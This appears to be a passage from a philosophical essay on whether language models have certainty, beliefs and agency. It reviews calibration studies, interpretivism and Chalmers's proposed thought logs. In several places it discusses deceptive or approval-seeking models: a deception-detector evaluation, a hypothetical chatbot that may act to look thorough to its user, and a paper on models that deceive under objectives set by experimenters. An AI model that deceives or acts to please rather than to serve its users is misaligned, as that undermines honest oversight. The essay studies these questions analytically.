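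The result did not extend to all models. Many instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to act as assistants, were overconfident. Base models that reasoned in writing before answering maths questions were underconfident. Their most common answer to a school maths problem was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next answer. A temperature of 1 is still a reasonable convention for the instruction-tuned models that most people use, but how often a model's answers agree at that temperature may not match how often it is right.

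### Whether the measures track a belief

Even a calibrated number may not be a credence. Keeling and Street make three claims about the practice of ascribing confidence to language models.

They first claim that researchers generally mean it literally when they ascribe confidence to a model. Researchers ascribe confidence about who directed a film as well as about which token comes next, so the ascriptions aren't shorthand for next-token probabilities. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. Several teams hope to build models that are honest about their own confidence, and they warn that a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the numbers can differ from what the model believes.

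Keeling and Street also claim that credences in language models plausibly exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They set aside models' own reports, because models learn to imitate human language. They put more weight on probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. But the information they pick up might not function as a belief, and even if it did, the belief might not come in degrees.

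Finally, they argue that current methods may not track credences even if models have them. The confidence a model states is one random draw from several numbers it could have given. Agreement between repeated answers depends on the sampling settings, and even with the right settings, nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the frequencies of answers reflect credences. Token probabilities are hard to convert into credences because they apply to tokens rather than propositions.

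Suppose a model is asked whether the hall hire is listed twice, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.15 and "Triangle" 0.05. If only "Yes" counts, its confidence is 0.50. Since "Sure" means the same, one might add it and get 0.60. One might then divide by 0.80, the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No", and get 0.75. But this leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the probability of writing "Probably" with the degree of belief the word expresses. Rewording the question can also change all five probabilities.

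The argument about random draws seems the weakest of these. An instrument whose readings fluctuate can still measure something, and researchers can average many runs or compute the expected answer directly, as Contreras did with questionnaire items. Keeling and Street accept that averaging might work. The gap between token probabilities and confidence in a proposition is a more serious problem.

### The same answers in three contexts

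Kim and Kang (2026) show how large the gap can be in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They gave five open instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from four datasets. This made 20 model-dataset pairs, with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated probability and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token confidence, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

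| Text in front of the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original prompt, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

For comparison, the stated probabilities had an average ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702.

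Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the original prompt, although the questions and answers were the same. The average expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, but the direction of the errors did. Mean token confidence was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. As a result, the better-calibrated measure switched between stated and token confidence in 8 of the 20 settings. Kim and Kang counted a switch only when the difference between the two measures was statistically clear in both contexts.

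AUROC for token confidence rose in all 20 settings. If the original prompt had only inflated the scores without changing the order of the answers, AUROC would have stayed the same, so the context also affects which answers receive the higher scores.

Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Telling the models to give only a short guess, without asking for a probability, raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even when it is correct. In the multiple-choice version of the test, both prompts asked for a single letter and calibration shifted little for four of the five models, which fits this explanation.

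The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, so small model size does not explain it. It was weaker in base models.

Stated confidence also depended on wording. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers, the models' stated confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form of a correct trivia answer than for an equally correct alternative. It was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

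Kim and Kang conclude that no context is a neutral baseline, and they advise people to read token confidence in the prompt where they will use it. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't make the number the model's real confidence. With the original prompt, token confidence was on average 0.187 higher for the answer the model had written under that prompt than for its answer to the same question under another prompt. With the bare question, the difference was only 0.008.

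### Measures that disagree

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, a loss of two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. The researchers had decided in advance that a stable property should give rank correlations of at least 0.60 between the formats. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and passing, and 0.25 between labels and passing.

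The passing format works like a bet. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering if

p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed two thirds. Yet when the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 27 per cent of the time. The correlations for the numbers were likely to be low in any case, because 87 per cent of the numbers were 90 or higher, and a score that hardly varies can't track much. That excuse does not cover the labels and the passes.

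Ghosh and colleagues also compared the labels with agreement across ten samples on 842 questions, converting both into probabilities. The labels had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The labels' probabilities stayed close to the average accuracy, much like those of the chatbot that always states 60 per cent.

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), the correct level of certainty was a matter of logic. The team gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, 300 stories that left a question open. In one, a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue one? The model was wrongly certain in 14 per cent of the stories when it had to complete a sentence, for instance with "is" or "might be". The figure was 27 per cent when it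 could answer "I don't know", and 80 per cent when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. (The rating prompt did not ask for an answer first, so some of the 5s could mean that the model was sure the question was open.)

The team then looked for features, meaning recurring patterns in the activations, that made the model write words such as "might". Strengthening 20 of them corrected about 94 per cent of 34 wrongly certain sentences. It also turned 30 of the 82 unwarranted answers into "I don't know" but changed only 1 of the 241 wrong ratings. The wording and the "I don't know" answers therefore seem to share a cause that has little influence on the ratings.

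Training can make stated confidence more informative. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence almost every time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a measure based on its token probabilities reached 0.701. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 questions ten times, then trained it to state 95 per cent confidence if all ten answers had been right, 5 per cent if none had, and values in between for the rest. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774, while a copy trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance.

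The result is exploratory, because Cacioli's original plan, which excluded questions the model usually got wrong, had failed. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 57 to 50 per cent, so it changed the answers as well as the confidence. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples, but this score seems to be based on how many of the samples were correct, which requires the answer key. Agreement among the samples alone would do worse, since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

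### Two raters and a definition

Judgements of tone can depend heavily on the definitions raters use. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from five models to 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without a crucial detail, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters sorted the replies by verbal uncertainty. "I think" and "might" made a reply hedged, "definitely" made it assertive, and a plain statement counted as qualified. On the replies that both raters scored, their agreement (kappa) was at first only 0.498. After they re-read the definitions and scored the replies again, it was 1.0 on 359 replies.

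The replies hadn't changed, so the first disagreement probably came from how the raters applied the categories, as one would expect if tone is frame-relative and the definitions supply the frame. However, raters can agree on which words a reply contains without agreeing on what those words express. The budget reply would count as hedged under this rule because it contains "I think", but Karl could accept that label and still read the phrase as politeness. The agreement would also be more convincing if new raters reached it using only the written definitions.

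The study also shows that two raters can agree and both be wrong. Their kappa for whether answers were correct was 0.853, but both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers instead of abstentions, as the rules required. The team later changed 247 labels. A written rule can therefore give a label a ground truth that doesn't depend on what the raters say, even though people chose the rule.

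The hedges were a poor guide to the models' accuracy. About three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and the three categories predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56. When the questions lacked a crucial detail, the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39 to 52 per cent, but the wrong answers did not contain significantly more hedges.

### One certainty or several

One could conclude from these studies that "certainty" refers to several different quantities in a model rather than one. Or certainty could be frame-relative, meaning that it has a definite value once someone specifies the prompt, the temperature and the sampling rule.

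Temperature fits the frame-relative reading well. Anyone who knows the odds at one temperature can compute them at another, just as one can convert a passenger's speed relative to the carriage into her speed relative to the track. Nobody has a comparable rule for prompts. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another. The order of the answers changed, so no increasing rescaling could convert one set of scores into the other. Each prompt yields a definite score, but the scores may not be values of one quantity. If a statement about certainty must also name the measure used, the frame-relative reading comes close to operationalism, in which every procedure defines its own kind of certainty.

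The frame-relative reading is also awkward if certainty is a degree of belief. Adding an instruction to keep the guess short raised mean token confidence from 0.185 to 0.562, although the instruction contains no information about who directed a film. It seems much more likely that token confidence partly measures something else, such as how well a short answer fits the prompt, than that the models' beliefs became much firmer for no good reason.

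A defender of a single credence could reply that poor instruments can make one quantity look like several, as early thermometers did. There is some evidence for a state behind the reports. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B already encodes information about its confidence just after the answer, before it states a rating. Copying activations from that position in a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, though the question and answer stayed the same. But *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that activations encode accuracy and stated confidence in nearly perpendicular directions, so a model can encode how likely it is to be right without stating it.

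The evidence favours treating a model's certainty as several partly connected quantities rather than a single credence, at least in the mostly small open models that these teams studied. The case for a single credence would be much stronger if one change inside a model shifted its wording, how often it declined to answer, its stated confidence rating and the agreement among its sampled answers together. When Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened certain features, the wording and the "I don't know" answers shifted, but the ratings hardly changed.

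## States as products of interpretation

Keeling and Street treat a credence as something a model either has or lacks, whatever the measures of confidence show. Interpretivists hold instead that to believe something is to be best interpreted as believing it. On this view, if the chatbot's handling of budgets makes most sense when we suppose it was 75 per cent sure about the hall hire, then it was 75 per cent sure, even if nothing inside the program resembles that number.

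### Interpreting a stranger

The view grew out of a thought experiment by Quine, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that it means "Lo, a rabbit" and asks "Gavagai?" when other rabbits and an owl appear. The speaker says yes to the rabbits and no to the owl. But a second translator, who wrote down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", would have got the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Quine thought that meaning contains nothing beyond what people can observe in behaviour, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translator is right.

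Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs, where an interpreter must work out both what a speaker means and what she believes. Someone who calls emeralds "blue" may mean green and correctly believe that emeralds are green, or she may mean blue and falsely believe that they are blue. Davidson's principle of charity tells the interpreter to attribute whatever meanings and beliefs make her behaviour most intelligible. This excludes wild interpretations, but Davidson thought that it leaves both readings of the emerald case open. He compared choosing between them to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which does not show that temperature is unreal.

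Neither Ines nor Karl knows what "I think" means in the budget reply or how strong a belief to ascribe to the chatbot. Each can adjust the meaning of the phrase to fit the strength of belief they ascribe.

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gave the interpreter more evidence. She knows every physical fact about a person and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six principles to guide her:

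- Charity: he believes and wants what he ought to, given his circumstances.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he asserts only what he takes to be very probably true.
- Generativity: his words have simple meanings that combine systematically.
- Manifestation: his attitudes show in his behaviour, including his speech.
- The triangle principle: what he means and believes stays the same whichever language the interpreter uses to report it.

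Truthfulness is the hardest principle to apply to a language model, because a user can ask it to play a liar. Lewis later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that the scheme of interpretation that best satisfies such principles is automatically correct. If several schemes tie, the person's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict.

### The intentional stance

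Daniel Dennett treated interpretation as a method of prediction. From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers intended, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants.

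Interpreting a system's behaviour can make it much easier to predict. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. Anyone could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that the pattern was playing chess could instead look for a good move, which would take seconds but would sometimes give the wrong prediction because the program might play badly.

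Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) apply the intentional stance to language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. For them, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one package manager when it uses another, then correct this in the prompt and expect better code.

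They also explain why the method is harder to use on models than on animals. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. For example, we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from how it acts, because we know that dogs want food. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. A model that only converses also takes few actions that could contradict its words, and its apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt.

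The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested sometimes passed up the chance to score points on questions for which they had stated high confidence. Perhaps the stated confidence was not their actual confidence, or they did not want the points, or no set of beliefs and desires fits them well. More capable models may be easier to interpret. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well an inferred belief predicts a model's outputs and found that predictability generally rises with capability. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

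### When interpretations tie

Interpretivism leads to an argument that some questions about a system's states have no determinate answer:

1. Only the best interpretation of a system fixes which states it is in.
2. Several interpretations can tie for best and still ascribe different states.
3. So where the tied interpretations differ, nothing decides which state the system is in.

Anyone who denies this conclusion has to reject interpretivism or show that such ties don't occur. The conclusion still allows some interpretations to be better than others. Someone could claim that the chatbot deleted the duplicate entry to annoy the treasurer, but they would then have to assume that it believed she disliked correct budgets, and invent more odd beliefs to explain its other replies. Dennett regards the need for so many extra beliefs as a good reason to call an interpretation wrong.

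Smith and colleagues give an everyday example of a tie. You arrive at the office without your keycard and say you left it at home. You might believe that it is on the bed, somewhere in the bedroom, on a flat surface or in a coat pocket. Many of these propositions would predict the same behaviour, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper truth about which one you believe.

The example supports only a mild form of the second premise. On every candidate interpretation, you believe the card is at home, and you may have no more specific belief. Further behaviour could also narrow the choice, such as ringing a flatmate and asking her to check your coat first. But if you hadn't thought about it before the call, the call may have created the belief. A tie between interpretations that contradict each other would be more troubling.

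### What makes a pattern real

Dennett argues that such ties are possible even if beliefs are real, using a general account of patterns. Listing every dot is the least efficient way to transmit a black-and-white picture, but a picture of random dots has no shorter description. If a picture does have a shorter description, Dennett counts the pattern it describes as real, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Giving the picture a short name doesn't count, because a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

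Suppose a chatbot has had 1,000 opportunities to do something that nobody requested, and a researcher records a 1 when it acted and a 0 when it waited. Listing the record takes 1,000 bits. A rule that predicts most of the entries can shorten it, provided the description also identifies the exceptions. If a share p of the n entries are exceptions, the cost is about

L + n × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

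L is the length of the rule in bits, and H(p) is the average number of bits per entry needed to mark the exceptions. H(p) is 1 when half the entries are exceptions, so a rule that is right only half the time saves no bits.

Jones has a rule that takes 20 bits to state and fails in 25 per cent of cases. The rule might be, for example, that the chatbot acts whenever the user seems to be in a hurry. Brown has a rule that takes 360 bits but fails in only 10 per cent of cases.

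| Description | Stating the rule | Marking the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | none | none | 1,000 bits |
| Jones's rule | 20 bits | 1,000 × 0.811 = 811 bits | 831 bits |
| Brown's rule | 360 bits | 1,000 × 0.469 = 469 bits | 829 bits |

Both rules give descriptions shorter than the list, so both describe real patterns. The two-bit difference between them means little, since a different code for writing down rules could reverse it. But the rules predict different outcomes in some cases. If they share 80 exceptions, they conflict in 190 cases, of which Brown's rule gets 170 right and Jones's 20. Using both rules together would not help, because that description would take about 849 bits.

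This tie is easily broken, however. If the rules shared only 25 exceptions, as one would expect by chance, a description that used both would take about 779 bits, fewer than either alone. More data would also break the tie, because a description includes its rule only once but has to mark every new exception. Over 10,000 entries with the same error rates, Jones's description would take about 8,133 bits and Brown's about 5,050. Researchers can run a language model as often as they like, so a shortage of data is rarely a good reason to declare a tie.

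Dennett gives a further reason to think that ties between interpretations can last. In his version of the example, Jones and Brown bet on what comes next. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones's simple rule is quicker to apply, so Jones can place more bets and may make just as much money. Which rule is better then depends on how much money is lost on each mistake and how much time the calculations take.

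Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes make opposite predictions, even about matters of life and death. When they bet on these predictions, each wins some of the time, and neither can find a pattern in his losses that would let him improve his interpretation. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. He departs from Davidson here because the two interpretations, unlike the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, lead to different predictions.

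Such a standoff seems less stable than Dennett suggests. If two equally accurate rules keep conflicting in a fixed share of cases, a third description can treat those cases as toss-ups and, with enough data, will be shorter than either. It would then be the best interpretation, even though it makes no firm prediction where Jones and Brown disagree and so leaves some questions about Ella open. Dennett could reply that the third description is too cumbersome for people to use, but the tie would then depend on the interpreters' limits as well as on Ella.

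### Real, relative or both

The patterns in the chatbot's record are real in the sense that, given a code, a rule shortens the record by the same amount whatever anyone thinks. Jones's rule shortens it by 169 bits even if nobody notices. Richard Rorty thought that the patterns people find in each other's behaviour exist only for the people who find them. Dennett replies with a comparison to astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He says that although people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, nobody has done so by betting on them.

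Which parts of the record count as the pattern and which as noise still depends on the interpretation. Suppose the chatbot waits even though the user is in a hurry. This is typical under Brown's rule, which predicts it, but a lapse under Jones's. Dennett describes two people who agree completely about what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He says there is no answer to which program it is really running.

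It therefore seems right to call such a state both real and frame-relative. Once someone specifies the rule, whether a case is an exception is a plain fact. This is weaker than the dependence on observers that makes a banknote money, because people's acceptance of Jones's rule does nothing to make it fit the record. (Some formal measures of goal-directedness make a similar comparison between a system's behaviour and what a goal would predict.)

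Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from a matching pattern of structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks many small processes could produce an orderly pattern without any of them resembling it. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) defends a similar view of beliefs with one of Dennett's examples. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though most have never had the thought, so it is unlikely that every belief has its own structure in the brain. The concept of belief is still useful for prediction.

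### A log of a model's thoughts

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, such as that the hall hire is in the budget twice. Finding out which concepts are active in a system is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system represents an outcome as a goal or as a prediction.

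Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, which would list a system's most important attitudes over time. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could instead record only the attitudes active at a given moment. A sample log for a chess program starts with the goal of winning, then lists a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and ends with the move.

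The trouble is that the budget reply could have come from more than one log.

| Entry | First log | Second log |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The budget is correct | The treasurer thinks the check was thorough |
| Judgement | The hall hire is in there twice | The hall hire is in there twice, and pointing it out will look thorough |
| Goal | Remove the duplicate | Remove the duplicate where she will notice |
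| Action | Delete one entry and tell her | Delete one entry and tell her |

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, makes this objection. If interpretation fixes a system's attitudes, and several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy all the constraints on interpretation, there may be no unique log to recover. The log's contents would depend on the interpreter's choices. This would be a serious problem for safety research, because whether a system is trustworthy seems to depend on which attitudes it has. The abstract concludes that philosophers must either reject interpretivism or find stricter constraints.

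The two logs in the table do not yet establish such a tie. A researcher could give the chatbot a budget without errors and see whether it invents an error, or let it correct an error that the treasurer will never hear about. If it behaved the same whether or not she could notice, the second log would be much less plausible. The objection works only if some pair of logs remains tied after every such test.

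### Adding constraints from inside

Chalmers's interpreter has the model's weights and activations as well as its behaviour, and knows how the model would respond under different conditions. Interpreters of people have nothing comparable. There is no complete theory yet of how such facts determine attitudes. Chalmers groups the existing theories by two principles. Under the information principle, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with, while under the use principle, it depends on how the state affects later processing and behaviour. Chalmers acknowledges that theories based on use often leave indeterminacies, which is one reason many theorists combine the two principles.

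Lewis uses a pocket calculator to illustrate how an internal state can get its interpretation from its usual role. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A defective calculator in the same state still has that number in the register, even if the state does something else there. An attitude could likewise be a physical state that usually plays a certain role in systems of the same kind. If researchers found, by reading or altering activations, a state that normally made a chatbot seek approval, its presence during the budget check would be evidence for the second log.

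It is unclear which systems count as "the same kind" as a given chatbot. They could be all copies of one model, all versions trained from the same base model, or all assistants with a similar design, and a state might play different roles in each group. Lewis recognised that a person's attitudes are also indeterminate when it is unclear which kind matters and the choice affects the interpretation.

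Lewis later added a preference for interpretations that use natural properties. For example, this favours reading "green" as green rather than as "green until a certain date and blue afterwards", even though both might fit everything the speaker has said so far. The preference excludes contrived interpretations, but wanting a correct budget is not obviously more natural than wanting to look thorough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that a tie between radically different interpretations would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. That is possible, and it gives us a reason to keep looking, but it is not evidence that a unique interpretation exists.

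### Accepting some indeterminacy

A thought log could also allow for ties between schemes of interpretation. Lewis suggests two ways to describe someone whose attitudes are indeterminate: report only what all the tied schemes agree on, or ascribe everything that any of them ascribes. For the budget reply, a log of the first type would record the judgement that the hall hire appears twice in the budget and leave the ultimate goal blank. A log of the second type would list both goals, being correct and looking thorough. That might be accurate, since a chatbot can want both, but the method would produce contradictions if one scheme ascribed a belief and another ascribed its opposite.

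Leaving blanks works well if the ties are like the keycard case, where the missing details rarely matter, but badly if they leave the system's goals open. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model is helping its users or only trying to please them would then get no answer. How much indeterminacy is tolerable therefore depends on which details the ties leave open, and nobody yet has a thought log that could show this.

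### Rejecting interpretivism

Some philosophers think interpretivism attributes mental states too readily. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, points out that we can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying it wants to clean the flat, though this doesn't describe how the machine works. DeVita would describe AI systems in psychologically neutral terms, for example as drawing on a store of information to produce an output with an estimate of certainty.

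In a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a more modest approach to avoiding overstatement, describing language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, whether or not it has a genuine one. DeVita considers such explanations hollow. They also don't solve the problem of ties, because when interpretations with different beliefs fit the behaviour equally well, the same tie arises for quasi-beliefs.

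Realists about representation hold that a system's internal states have their content regardless of how anyone interprets them. Goldstein and Levinstein take this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They survey informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation (the last explain a state's content by its function) and apply them to language models. They separately examine the models' dispositions to act. If one of these theories is correct, two interpretations could predict behaviour equally well even though one is false.

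But realists also have to say which content a state has, and this can be difficult even in simple cases. When a fly passes a frog, a state occurs in the frog's nervous system that makes the frog snap at the fly. In the frog's usual surroundings, this state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. When the frog snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet that it can't eat, it has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". Correlation in the usual surroundings doesn't determine which of these contents the state has, so realists need something else that does.

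### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, responds that the theorist chooses which content to assign, depending on what they are studying. Someone who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that the state means "fly". "Food" suits a study of how the state helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" suits a study of how the mechanism works. Egan calls content a gloss, an informal characterisation that serves a purpose. In her view, there is no special relation of representing between the state and the fly, and a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none.

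Egan's theory treats a system's causal structure and the computation it carries out as real, but takes a pragmatic view of what the system's states mean. Suppose a pattern of activations in a language model appears when its answer is likely to be wrong, when the topic is rare and when it is about to hedge. Researchers could gloss the pattern as uncertainty, unfamiliarity or caution, depending on what they wanted to explain. The pattern's causes and effects would be the same under each gloss. Whether the model is uncertain would therefore depend on the gloss, but predictions about its behaviour need not.

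Critics have attacked both halves of this combination. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content is sometimes part of a neuroscientific theory and not a gloss on it. *Minds by Degrees*, a draft by Stafiniak and the AI model Claude, cites an experiment on how people judge arguments that switch between two senses of a word. People tended to accept the switch for "dinner" (the event and the food) but not for "bat". The draft argues that a mere gloss wouldn't produce this difference. That seems right, but Egan can attribute the difference to real structures that process the two words differently, and the experiment doesn't show that those structures have one determinate content.

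A more serious objection is that the computation may need interpreting too. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high, and low otherwise. The function it computes depends on which voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
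| Low, high | High | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 0 |
| High, low | High | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 0 |
| High, high | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

The gate computes OR on the first reading, because the output is 1 if either input is 1, and AND on the second, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. For the gate taken alone, the two readings are like Davidson's temperature scales, since anyone can convert one into the other and both predict the same voltages.

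Shagrir then connects the gate to a robotic arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its gripping surface. If high voltages stand for pressure, a high output means pressure on at least one side, and OR explains how the arm moves. If low voltages stand for pressure, a low output means pressure on both sides, and AND explains how it moves. Shagrir holds that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If he is right, and if representation is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too, which is a problem for Egan's realism about mechanisms.

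Egan could give up the claim that there is one correct mathematical description of the gate and keep only the causal structure. But other philosophers whom Shagrir cites try to settle which function the gate computes by appealing to its causal connections or its environment. The sensors and the arm are wired in a particular way whatever anyone says. If the wiring determines the function, what the gate computes depends on things outside the gate, but not on an interpreter.

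## Agency relative to a choice of frame

The wiring around an electronic gate may determine what the gate computes without an interpreter. Agency is harder to determine, because people first have to decide where a system ends and what its task includes. Ines and Karl disagree more about the budget reply's agency than about its arousal or certainty. Ines scores the agency 6 and Karl scores it 2, because they differ on whether deleting the duplicate entry was part of the job.

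Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement of agency rests on choices of this kind. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they take four conditions for it largely from an account that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
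2. Nobody can judge whether a system meets these conditions without first choosing where its boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.
3. Each of these choices is arbitrary.
4. So whether a system has agency depends on a set of arbitrary choices, which together make up a reference frame.

The first two premises are enough to make agency frame-relative if different frames sometimes lead to different verdicts. The third is much stronger because it implies there is no good reason to prefer one frame to another.

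### A thermostat in different frames

Abel and colleagues illustrate the argument with a thermostat, which can seem to have agency or lack it depending on the choices.

| Condition | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The control box alone | The box together with the heater or its designers |
| Source of action | The box turns the heater on | The cold air trips a switch in the box |
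| Goal | It aims to keep the room at the temperature on the dial | It has no aim and only reacts to cold |
| Adaptivity | Its output changes with the temperature, so it adapts | Its switching rule never changes, so it doesn't adapt |

For the boundary, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, who pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same choice arises with the budget reply, where the language model only produced text and a surrounding program deleted the entry. If the boundary includes only the model, the deletion took place in its environment, but if it also includes the program, the chatbot deleted the entry.

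The boundary gives the weakest support for relativity. A suitcase weighs less than the suitcase and its clothes together because these are two different objects, not because weight is relative to a boundary. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that their case also rests on the other three conditions.

Goals are a more serious problem, because any system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't exclude such goals. If every action earns a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so that reward is consistent with any behaviour. People therefore need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, such as counting only goals that help to explain what the system does.

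It seems clear that a bird is the source of its own flapping and that a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Language models are harder to classify. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and points out that a model's training and input together cause its response. If experimenters give a model an objective that calls for deception and the model then deceives, the objective may have come entirely from outside the model. According to the paper, no known experiment has ruled out this explanation.

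What counts as "outside" again depends on the boundary. If we draw it around the model and its training process, an objective the model acquired in training came from inside. If the boundary excludes everything that shaped a system, then people have no goals of their own either, since genes and upbringing shaped their goals.

### Agents and devices

Others had already tried to make such judgements by calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance. A device description lists how a system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best step towards it. If the two kinds of description start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

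P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and what was directly in front of the triangle. In the agent descriptions, the goal was one of the balloons.

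| Behaviour | Favoured description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

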